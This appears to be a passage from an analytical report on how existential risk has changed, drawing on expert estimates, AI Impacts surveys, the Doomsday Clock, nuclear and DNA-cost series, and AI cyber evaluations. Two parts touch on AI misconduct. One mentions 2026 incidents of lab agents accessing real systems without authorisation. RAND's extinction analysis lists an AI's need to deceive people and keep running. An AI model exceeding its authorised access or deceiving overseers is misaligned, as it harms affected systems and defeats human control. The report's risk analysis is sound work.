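| 1992–2021 | 0.11–1%; 10% for 2017 (Stavridis) | The number of nuclear-armed states | American and Russian warheads | Whether war became less likely as arsenals shrank |
| 2022–2026 | 0.05–0.24% for 10 million deaths (Williams and colleagues); 17% (Hellman) | Tension between Russia and NATO | Nothing that anyone measured | Whether the increase is large, and whether it will last |

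## Reading expert estimates as a series over time

Nuclear war is only one source of existential risk, and most of the others have no record of near misses to count, so estimates of the total risk rest on judgement. Researchers have published such estimates for about thirty years, and the figures look like a history of the risk when arranged by date.

### Estimates from 1996 to 2026

The philosopher John Leslie gave one of the earliest estimates in *The End of the World* (1996), a 30% chance that humanity would die out within five centuries. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, but he named no date. A year later the astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century*, gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. His estimate includes a collapse from which the survivors rebuilt, though people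 often quote it as a forecast of extinction.

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%. Participants gave 5% each to superintelligent AI and to weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), and 1% to nuclear war. Part of the 2008 total comes from nanotechnology, which few later surveys ask about.

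In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put total existential risk at 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at 1 in 10, more than half of the total. He put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. Unusually, he also estimated past risk, at about 1 in 100 during the twentieth century.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged.

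AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. It asks only about the risk from AI, and it asks for the probability of either human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. In 2023 the median answer was 5%, whether or not the question set a limit of a hundred years.

Estimates from September 2026 imply much higher yearly rates. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express noted that this was his personal view, not the company's. In the same week Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate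 for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, nearly six times Ord's rate for all hazards together.

A month later the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 35 experts, published a list of 17 threats and found that two of them, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, could cause human extinction this century. The journal's editorial called the likelihood of both "low", according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. "Low" does not convert to a yearly rate, because a superforecaster might use the word for 1 in 1,000 and someone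 else for 1 in 20.

| Year | Who gave the estimate | Event | Period | Estimate | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Leslie | Extinction | 500 years | 30% | 0.07% |
| 2002 | Bostrom | Existential catastrophe | None stated | At least 25% | None |
| 2003 | Rees | End of present civilisation | To 2100 | 50% | 0.71% |
| 2008 | Oxford conference participants (median) | Extinction | To 2100 | 19% | 0.23% |
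| 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 6 | 0.18% |
| 2022 | Tournament experts (median) | Extinction | To 2100 | 6% | 0.08% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters (median) | Extinction | To 2100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2023 | AI researchers (median) | Extinction or disempowerment, from AI only | 100 years | 5% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | AI researchers (median) | The same | None stated | 10% | None |
| 2026 | Hubinger | Extinction, from AI only | 10 years | Over 10% | Over 1% |
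| 2026 | Hinton | Extinction, from AI only | 10 years | 10% | 1% |
| 2026 | Lancet Commission and editorial | Extinction, from nuclear war or malicious AI | To 2100 | "Low" | None |

### Why the table is not a trend line

The last column falls from 0.71% in 2003 to between 0.01% and 0.08% in 2022, then rises to 1% in 2026. Leslie and the tournament experts, 26 years apart, give almost the same rate. Besides the date, each of these comparisons changes the event, the period or the people, any of which can move an estimate as much as a real trend would. If the column did show a real trend, the world would have become at least nine times safer in two decades and then at least thirteen times more dangerous in four years.

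The tournament shows how much estimates depend on the event being forecast, because the same people answered several questions at the same time. The median expert gave a 20% chance to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 and 6% to extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Rees's 50% was for civilisational collapse, which is a different event again, and nobody can say how much lower his estimate for extinction would have been.

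The periods that estimates cover differ just as widely. Newspapers can report both Ord's 10% for AI within a century and Hinton's 10% within a decade as "a 10% risk", but the second implies ten times the yearly rate. Leslie's 30% covers five centuries, which averages 0.07% a year. If he had expected all the danger in the first century, the average for that century would be 0.36% a year.

Spreading the risk evenly over the decade also misstates Hubinger's view. He considers the risk from today's models low and worries about a later superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. If the first five years carried no risk, the other five would have to carry more than 2.1% a year. So his estimate is compatible with a present hazard close to zero.

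The choice of respondents can outweigh both of these effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, the organisers asked the audience a close variant of the AI Impacts question. The median answer was about 50%, ten times that of the researchers in 2023. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. The wording also differed slightly, since the organisers asked about "unimpeded" AI progress and offered ranges to choose from, and AI had developed for more than two years between the surveys. Even so, a tenfold rise in the risk itself is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

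Several people in the table also influenced one another. Bostrom helped run the 2008 survey and founded the Oxford institute where Ord later worked. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, Broad and Metz quote two critics who think that this community settled on its view of AI before the technology had shown much power and has interpreted events to fit that view ever since. Early belief does not make a forecast wrong, and anyone who predicted fast progress in AI has been right about that. But four estimates from people who know each other's work are weaker evidence than four independent ones.

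### Figures from 2026 that cannot be added

AI has become prominent enough that new risk estimates appear almost every month, and many are impossible to place in a series. Geoffrey Irving, who formerly worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not agree to slow down. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records both estimates.

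Williams's figure of 70% over three years converts to 40% a year, but only if his condition holds. An overall rate also depends on how likely he thinks the condition is. If he thought it had an even chance of holding and that there was no danger otherwise, the total would be 35% over three years, or 14% a year. In that case, quoting the 70% without the condition would nearly triple the yearly rate.

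Irving's estimate comes from a set of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks. Palisade also interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. It found its interviewees through its own contacts, and those with something to say were the most likely to accept. Palisade says the sample is not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Such interviews show that some insiders hold these views, but not how common the views are or whether they have spread.

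Larger surveys have different problems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. A 10% chance over five years is equivalent to a hazard of 2.1% a year. But the study's examples of catastrophe were a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which a bad hurricane can cause. Using these figures as estimates of existential risk would greatly overstate it.

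Other surveys don't ask for probabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of American leadership. An expert who would tolerate very little risk could give that answer while thinking the risk was tiny. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% answered "very plausible" and 33% "somewhat plausible". One respondent may use "somewhat plausible" to mean a 2% chance and another to mean 40%.

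The Lancet Commission's numbers are hard to use for a similar reason. The Commission estimated that malicious AI could cause the loss of about 10.4 billion years of healthy life by 2100, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*. That is a little over one year for each person now alive. Most of them would lose far more if humanity went extinct in the next few decades, so the figure must either describe a smaller disaster or give extinction very little weight. CNN also reported that the forecasters who worked with the Commission diverged widely on AI. According to UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity*, the Commission plans to update its assessment every year. Those updates could eventually form a useful series if the method stays the same.

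### The same question, asked again

AI Impacts has come closest to producing a series of expert estimates over time. It has asked almost identical questions in every round of its surveys, and its respondents are researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It also asks them when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

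| Survey | Researchers | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

(The 2016 figure comes from a question about "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example. AI Impacts added the question about extinction or disempowerment later.)

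The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, which exaggerates how much more dangerous researchers thought AI had become. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Respondents favour round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their minds. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to the worst outcomes. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) puts the 2023 share between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question. If the 2024 share had been 49%, the median would probably have stayed below 10%.

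Even the smaller rise in the mean could partly be chance. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives a standard deviation of 23 percentage points for the 1,321 answers from 2023. In 2024, 1,489 people answered across three versions of the question. If about half of them saw the general version, as in 2023, and their answers had the same standard deviation, the standard error of the difference between the two means is √(23²/1,321 + 23²/745), or about 1.05 points. The observed rise of 2.1 points is twice that, so the mean probably did rise, but not by much.

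In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that the result cannot be due to researchers who worry about extinction being more willing to fill in the survey. The invitation does not mention risk, and about 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. She claims only that the answers reflect what the researchers think, not that they are accurate.

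The sample has still changed. In 2023 AI Impacts expanded it from two publication venues to six, and the response rate fell from 15% that year to 10% in 2024. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who see new systems first, publish less than they used to and are probably underrepresented. AI Impacts published the latest answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, so they cannot show whether opinion changed after the events of summer 2026.

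The annual risk from AI can rise even if the estimated probability of catastrophe is fairly stable, because researchers now expect advanced AI much sooner. In 2016 they expected it in 45 years, and in 2024 in 18. Spreading the earlier median estimate of 5% over 45 years gives 0.11% a year, and spreading the later one of 10% over 18 years gives 0.59%. This calculation is crude, since an AI catastrophe is presumably more likely after advanced AI exists than before. On a logarithmic scale, shorter timelines account for about half of the increase in the annual rate. That half would remain even if the median had doubled only because of rounding.

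The dates also depend on how the question is worded. When the 2024 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the even-chance date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Changing a few words can shift the expected date more than eight years of progress have.

Kauk put the same extinction question to 241 large language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the human researchers in 2023. Newer models' answers were closer together but not higher. Kauk warns that the models probably repeat what people have written, including the published surveys, so combining their answers with the human ones may count the same opinions twice.

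Individuals sometimes repeat a forecast too. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years at 10–20%, or 0.35–0.74% a year. In 2026 his figure was 10% within a decade, or 1.05% a year. The increase can't come from a change of forecaster, but in 2026 he was agreeing with a figure someone else had already made famous. He has also called such numbers "a wild guess".

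### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is the longest-running series on this subject. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the American bomb, first put it on its cover in 1947. The Bulletin moves the hands towards midnight when it thinks the world has become more dangerous.

| Year | Time to midnight | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First appearance |
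| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet tests of thermonuclear devices |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and an arms reduction treaty |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | The same dangers; the closest setting so far |

Nothing justifies treating the Doomsday Clock's distance to midnight as the inverse of the risk. Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who designed the cover, chose the original seven minutes because it looked good. Under the inverse rule, the risk would have risen twelvefold between 1991 and 2026, or 7.1% a year. Starting from 1953 instead gives growth of 0.5% a year, and the years from 1947 to 1991 give a decline of 2% a year, so the choice of years determines whether the risk appears to rise or fall.

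The clock also did not reflect what may have been the most dangerous weeks of the whole period. It stood at seven minutes to midnight before, during and after the Cuban missile crisis, and its next move, in 1963, was away from midnight, to twelve minutes. That is reasonable if the clock tracks long-term conditions, since the crisis ended before anyone could have reset it and the two sides then signed a treaty restricting nuclear tests, but a hazard rate has to include short periods of high risk.

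The clock's settings of two minutes to midnight in 1953 and 85 seconds in 2026 are judgements by different people about different sets of dangers. One editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, set the clock until his death in 1973, and a board of experts has set it since. In 2007 the Bulletin began to count climate change as well as nuclear weapons, and it later added biological threats and AI.

The clock records how alarmed one institution was at each date and the reasons it gave, which can be a useful check on other sources. In 1984, for example, the Bulletin moved the hands to three minutes to midnight, which fits poorly with the low figure in FEMA's 1983 guide.

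### Which hazards are rising

A forecaster who compares each hazard with its own past avoids some of these problems. Ord did this in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), which reviews what had changed since his book. He judged that existential risk had fallen for climate change and risen for nuclear war. For pandemics and AI, he found many changes but no clear overall direction, as Broad and Metz also report.

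His reasons differ by hazard. The highest greenhouse gas emissions pathways had come to look less likely, and climate scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expect from a given amount of carbon dioxide. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised nuclear tensions, and a new arms race looked possible. Vaccines had improved, but the response to the Covid-19 pandemic had been poor, and AI might help someone design a pathogen. AI had advanced quickly, but governments had begun to take its dangers seriously.

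The changes in nuclear and climate risk, the two whose direction is clear, have little effect on Ord's total. If the nuclear risk had tripled from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the climate risk had fallen from 0.1% to zero, his total would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, from 16.7% to 16.8%. An increase in the AI estimate from 10% to 11% would add about ten times as much. Whether his total rose or fell therefore depends mainly on the two hazards whose direction he was unsure about.

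RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) judged that the overall risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. It attributed the rise to hazards that people create or influence, not to asteroids or volcanoes. RAND prepared the assessment under the law that defines global catastrophic and existential risk in the U.S. Code.

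Ord and RAND differ on climate change because they were assessing different events. RAND's category includes disasters from which civilisation recovers, and those can become more likely as the planet warms. Ord was concerned with warming so extreme that humanity never recovers, which the evidence on emissions had made less likely. Both agree that nuclear danger has increased, and their agreement is among the better evidence for a recent rise in any single hazard. However, it does not show how large the rise was, and both were reacting to the same war.

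Ord's estimate of 1% for the twentieth century allows a longer comparison within one author's estimates. If nearly all of that risk fell after 1945, the average was 0.018% a year, a tenth of his rate for the century from 2020. Placing the two rates at the midpoints of their periods, around 1973 and 2070, gives exponential growth of 2.4% a year, but a hyperbola or a single sudden jump would fit two points just as well. The later rate is also a prediction, based mostly on Ord's expectations about AI.

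His two figures are also hard to reconcile on nuclear war, which presumably made up most of the twentieth-century risk. He put the risk from nuclear war at only 0.1% for the following hundred years, or 0.001% a year. If the whole earlier 1% was nuclear, the yearly rate fell eighteenfold. Smaller arsenals could explain some of that fall. He may also have judged the Cold War partly by what people at the time had reason to fear, as Bostrom did with the 1945 test.

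AI accounts for most of Ord's total, so it would help to have evidence about it that doesn't depend on asking people for a probability. RAND tried to provide some in a 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The team hypothesized that AI could not kill everyone because people are too numerous and too widely scattered, then tried to disprove this. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the team concluded that some people would probably survive even if all 12,000 or so nuclear warheads were detonated. An engineered pandemic came closer to causing extinction, but an AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves at once. The team also found that a few hundred megatons of certain very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable.

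For each route, an AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control over physical systems such as chemical plants, and the ability to persuade or deceive people and to keep operating without human maintenance. The Sociable's *RAND Wargames To See If AI Could Wipe Out Humanity* lists the same four conditions. They apply to extinction, not to a permanent loss of control over humanity's future. The half of AI researchers surveyed in 2024 who answered 10% or more may have had that loss of control in mind. RAND also did not attach a probability to the conditions. But researchers can test successive AI systems for control of physical systems, persuasion and independent operation, and so measure how these capabilities grow without asking anyone how likely extinction is.

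## Measuring the growth of dangerous capability and of access to it

As with AI capabilities, analysts can measure older technologies directly, for example by counting nuclear warheads or tracking the price of DNA. These measures are inputs to the risk, and estimating the risk itself from them requires further assumptions.

The risk depends on how much harm a technology can do (capability), how many states, groups and people can use it (access), and everything that prevents its use or limits the damage (defence). Defence includes deterrence, screening of DNA orders, vaccines and software patches.

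If 100 people a year try to misuse a technology and defences stop 98% of them, two succeed. If cheaper equipment then doubles the number of attempts, four succeed, or still two if defences improve enough to stop 99%. Wider access therefore raises the risk only if defences fall behind. The same is true of capability, since a deadlier virus need not kill more people if vaccines improve enough. But defences must keep improving to hold the risk constant. If attempts double every five years, the share that succeeds must halve every five years, from 2% now to about 0.06% after 25 years.

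Defence is the hardest of the three to measure, because only a real attack tests it fully. As a result, most available figures describe capability or access.

### Warheads and nuclear-armed states

The world had a handful of nuclear warheads at the end of 1945 and about 70,300 at the peak in 1986. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates that about 12,187 remained at the start of 2026. That is a fall of 83% in 40 years, equivalent to halving every 16 years, although most of the decline happened in the 1990s.

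Of the 12,187 warheads, about 2,440 are retired and awaiting dismantlement. The other 9,745 are in military stockpiles. These stockpiles grew in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The total number of warheads is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, think it likely that new warheads will soon outnumber those dismantled each year.

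According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), usable warheads rose by 131 between January 2025 and January 2026, though the size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Russia accounts for 91 of these, but Kristensen and Korda say the Russian figure rose partly because they reassessed it using new information. China added 20 warheads, and India and North Korea added 10 each, so the increase outside Russia was 40, or less than 1%.

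Several organisations publish nearly identical warhead totals, but these are not independent checks on one another. Kristensen and Korda work on the Federation of American Scientists' estimates and also write SIPRI's chapter. The Federation cooperates on the Ban Monitor and supplies the data for Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026), which covers 1945 to 2026. Less official data is also available for making the estimates. Britain and France have stopped publishing figures for their arsenals, and New START, under which the United States and Russia limited their long-range weapons and declared how many they had deployed, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

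Counting warheads also ignores differences in their destructive power, which Our World in Data warns are substantial. North Korea's tests alone included two explosions of 10–20 kilotons and one of more than 150. The danger also may not shrink in proportion to the number of warheads. India and Pakistan together now have about 360, and the nuclear winter studies that Hellman cites suggest that a war on that scale could starve up to a billion people. If so, an 83% cut still leaves far more warheads than such a disaster would require.

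The number of nuclear-armed states rose from seven in 1985 to nine now, or about 0.6% a year, and no state has joined since 2006. After the United States and the Soviet Union, Britain first tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel has never confirmed its arsenal. South Africa built a few weapons and dismantled them around 1990. The 1985 count includes South Africa but not India, which had tested a device but not yet built an arsenal. Neither count includes states that could build a weapon quickly.

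Since the mid-1980s, the number of warheads has fallen sharply, while the number of governments that could use them has risen by two. The warhead count is probably the better guide to extinction risk, since the United States and Russia own about 86% of all warheads and only a war involving them could approach the largest scale. The number of nuclear-armed states matters more for the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon at all. Neither indicator includes defence, so neither changed when the end of New START weakened one form of it.

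### The cost of reading and writing DNA

Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which few governments can make. Biology has no equivalent bottleneck, so analysts often measure access by price. The best-known series tracks the cost of sequencing, or reading, a human genome. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which reproduces figures from the U.S. National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), shows that cost falling from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, a roughly 190,000-fold drop. DataHub says Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip every two years, would give a 100-fold improvement over the same period. Ten doublings give about 1,000-fold, so sequencing outpaced Moore's law by a factor of about 190, rather than the 1,900 implied by DataHub's figure.

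For gene synthesis, or writing DNA to order, *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* gives a fall from about $25 per base pair (one "letter" of the code) in 1999 to less than $0.15 today. An intermediate figure of 39 cents in 2011 comes from *Harnessing DNA Synthesis to Develop Rapid Responses to Emerging and Pandemic Pathogens*. The time a price takes to halve is the number of years × ln 2 / ln(starting price / final price), which gives:

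| Cost | Period | From | To | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a human genome | 2001–2006 | $95 million | $14 million | 1.8 years |
| | 2006–2015 | $14 million | $1,500 | 8 months |
| | 2015–2022 | $1,500 | $500 | 4 years |
| Writing one base pair | 1999–2011 | $25 | $0.39 | 2 years |
| | 2011–2026 | $0.39 | $0.15 | 11 years |

Both declines have slowed sharply. Extending the 1999–2011 trend in synthesis prices to 2026 gives about 0.2 cents per base pair, roughly one-seventieth of the actual price. Statements that DNA is getting exponentially cheaper often still refer to the earlier period.

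Sequencing may have become cheaper since the official series ended in 2022, but the newer figures come from manufacturers. Labiotech's *The past, present, and future of genome sequencing* reports that the Chinese company MGI got below $100 per genome in 2023, and Future Timeline (2026) reports a claim of $100 for a compact machine in February 2026, so the manufacturers' claims show no fall between those years. NHGRI's $500 includes labour, administration and equipment, and NHGRI warns that companies differ in what they count, so a manufacturer's $100 does not necessarily mean that the cost has fallen fivefold.

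The price of DNA synthesis also depends on what the customer is buying. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* reports that the price has fallen more than a thousandfold from over $10 per nucleotide in 2002, which implies around one cent, not 15. The lower figure is probably for short strands made in bulk and the higher one for finished genes.

The same paper measures access more directly by estimating how many people have the skills to assemble an infectious virus from synthetic DNA. Dozens had them in 2002, when researchers first did it, and many thousands do now. If the number grew from 50 to 5,000 over 22 years, it doubled about every three years. These figures are rough, but they suggest that skills kept spreading after prices had begun to level off. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a similar spread among customers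 for synthetic nucleic acids, who now include community laboratories and buy from a global network of suppliers.

Experts disagree about how much any of this adds to the risk. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* says it is one of the field's "myths" that cheap, outsourced DNA synthesis will make it easier for terrorists to create biological weapons. A person who can afford the DNA still needs expertise, equipment and a reason to do harm. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that people with the motive rarely have the skill. On that view, what matters is how many people have both, which no price series measures. Cheap sequencing and synthesis also speed up work on vaccines and the identification of new diseases, so part of the apparent growth in access is an improvement in defence.

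### What the laboratory trial found

AI could give people who have a motive to cause harm the skills they lack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Of the 153 participants, 5.2% of those with access to leading AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

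These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold effect in mid-2025, but it doesn't show whether there was a modest effect or none.

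Computer-based tests had suggested a much larger effect. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by one of the trial's researchers for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet. Using such scores as a direct measure of laboratory risk would have overestimated it.

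Whether the gap will last depends on why it exists. If novices failed because they lacked the manual skill for laboratory work, better models will make little difference. But SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the AI systems and found that the systems often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes. The trial gives a baseline for mid-2025, but measuring a trend would require repeating the test with later models.

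### How slowly biological defences have changed

One of the main defences is screening, in which DNA suppliers check whether an order could contain part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin. In 2007 a US government advisory board recommended requiring suppliers to do this. By 2024 no country had made screening compulsory, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*.

A 2024 US framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, but other buyers could still use suppliers that did not screen. In May 2025, an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

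Meanwhile, the government set 13 October 2026 as the date for a stricter standard, under which suppliers must catch sequences with dangerous functions even if they don't resemble anything on an official list. Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that eleven days before that date, the government had not issued the promised guidance on how to apply the standard. Homeland Security News Wire later listed a report in *Science* that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. Suppliers operate worldwide, so a customer blocked by one country's rules may still be able to order from a supplier in another.

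Governments are also spending on defence. In autumn 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Spending is easier to track than protection, but it is only an input. A better indicator would be the share of dangerous test orders that suppliers catch, measured the same way every year.

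### AI cyber capability

RAND included control over physical systems among the conditions for an AI system to cause extinction, and breaking into computer networks is one way to gain that control. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well leading models can break into networks. For each task, AISI measures or estimates how long a human expert would need. It then calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

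AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports its November 2025 estimate that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's tests of software tasks gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

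Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both of AISI's trends. At one doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16-minute tasks to 12-hour tasks, the longest in the suite, would take about 26 months. Mythos Preview reached 12-hour tasks less than a year after Sonnet 4.5 and succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks. As a result, AISI can no longer measure how much longer a task the best models could complete, and it does not know whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. The estimates for long tasks also rest on those six tasks, and AISI has timed human experts on only a few of them.

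AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task so that results stay comparable over time, which makes the models look weaker than they are. The absence of active defenders in the tests has the opposite effect. In a larger exercise, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, but AISI had already given it access to the network and nobody was trying to stop it. The same skills help defenders, who report large advances in finding weaknesses in their own software. The effect on risk depends on whether they repair those weaknesses before attackers can use them. A time horizon is also a poor measure of harm, since a 12-hour hacking task is not 45 times as damaging as a 16-minute one.

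### How AI capability spreads

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor customers, refuse requests and withdraw access. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy. A common measure of access is therefore the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model first reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

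If the lag is constant, dangerous capability grows as fast in open models as in the leading laboratories, only later. With a one-year lag, open models could handle tasks about a third as long as the best closed models could if task length doubles every 8 months, and about a sixth as long if it doubles every 4.7 months. In both cases, defenders have only a year between the first closed model with a given skill and the first open model that gives anyone access to it. The lag is therefore useful for judging defences as well as access. If hospitals or power companies take two years to repair a type of weakness, a one-year lag leaves them exposed for a year.

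An open model that matches a closed one on a benchmark may still be less capable in a real attack, and its developers may have tuned it to do well on the benchmark. The lag between open and closed models would also fall to zero immediately if someone stole and published the weights of the best model.

Models can also cause harm without an outsider gaining access to them. In incidents in 2026, AI laboratories' own agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, accessed real computer systems without authorisation. The incidents are evidence, which tests in a simulation could not have provided, that a model's skills can work outside a test environment and that the laboratories' containment, a form of defence, can fail. They also complicate any count of capable actors as states, groups and people, because the intrusions could happen without anyone intending them.

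Counting such incidents would not be enough to measure how fast the risk is growing. A laboratory might report twice as many because its agents behave worse, because it runs twice as many agents, or because it has become better at detecting and disclosing what they do. If reported incidents doubled while agent activity grew tenfold, the rate per unit of activity would have fallen by 80%. The total would still have doubled, and if every intrusion carries the same danger, the risk depends on that total. An analyst would need to know both the amount of activity and the severity of each incident, since most intrusions are nowhere near a global catastrophe.

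### The indicators compared

None of these series measures existential risk directly. Connecting each one to the risk requires a different assumption, and several of those assumptions are more doubtful than the data. The series also measure different quantities, so averaging their growth rates would not produce a growth rate for the risk.

| Indicator | Growth rate | Direction since 1985 | Assumption needed to read it as risk |
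|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear warheads | −4% a year since 1986 | Down | Every warhead adds the same danger |
| Usable warheads | +1.4% in 2025, partly from a revised estimate | Down, then up since 2017 | Larger stockpiles make a war likelier or deadlier |
| Nuclear-armed states | +0.6% a year since 1985 | Up, but level since 2006 | Each state is equally likely to start a war |
| Cost of reading a genome | Halved every 4 years, 2015–2022 | Down since the series began in 2001 | Cheap sequencing helps attackers more than defenders |
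| Cost of writing DNA | Halved every 11 years since 2011 | Down since 1999 | Price is what holds attackers back |
| People able to build a virus from synthetic DNA | Doubled about every 3 years since 2002 | Up | A fixed share of them would do harm |
| Effect of AI on novices in the laboratory | None; one trial, about 1.4-fold (0.74–2.62) | No series | Later models have the same effect |
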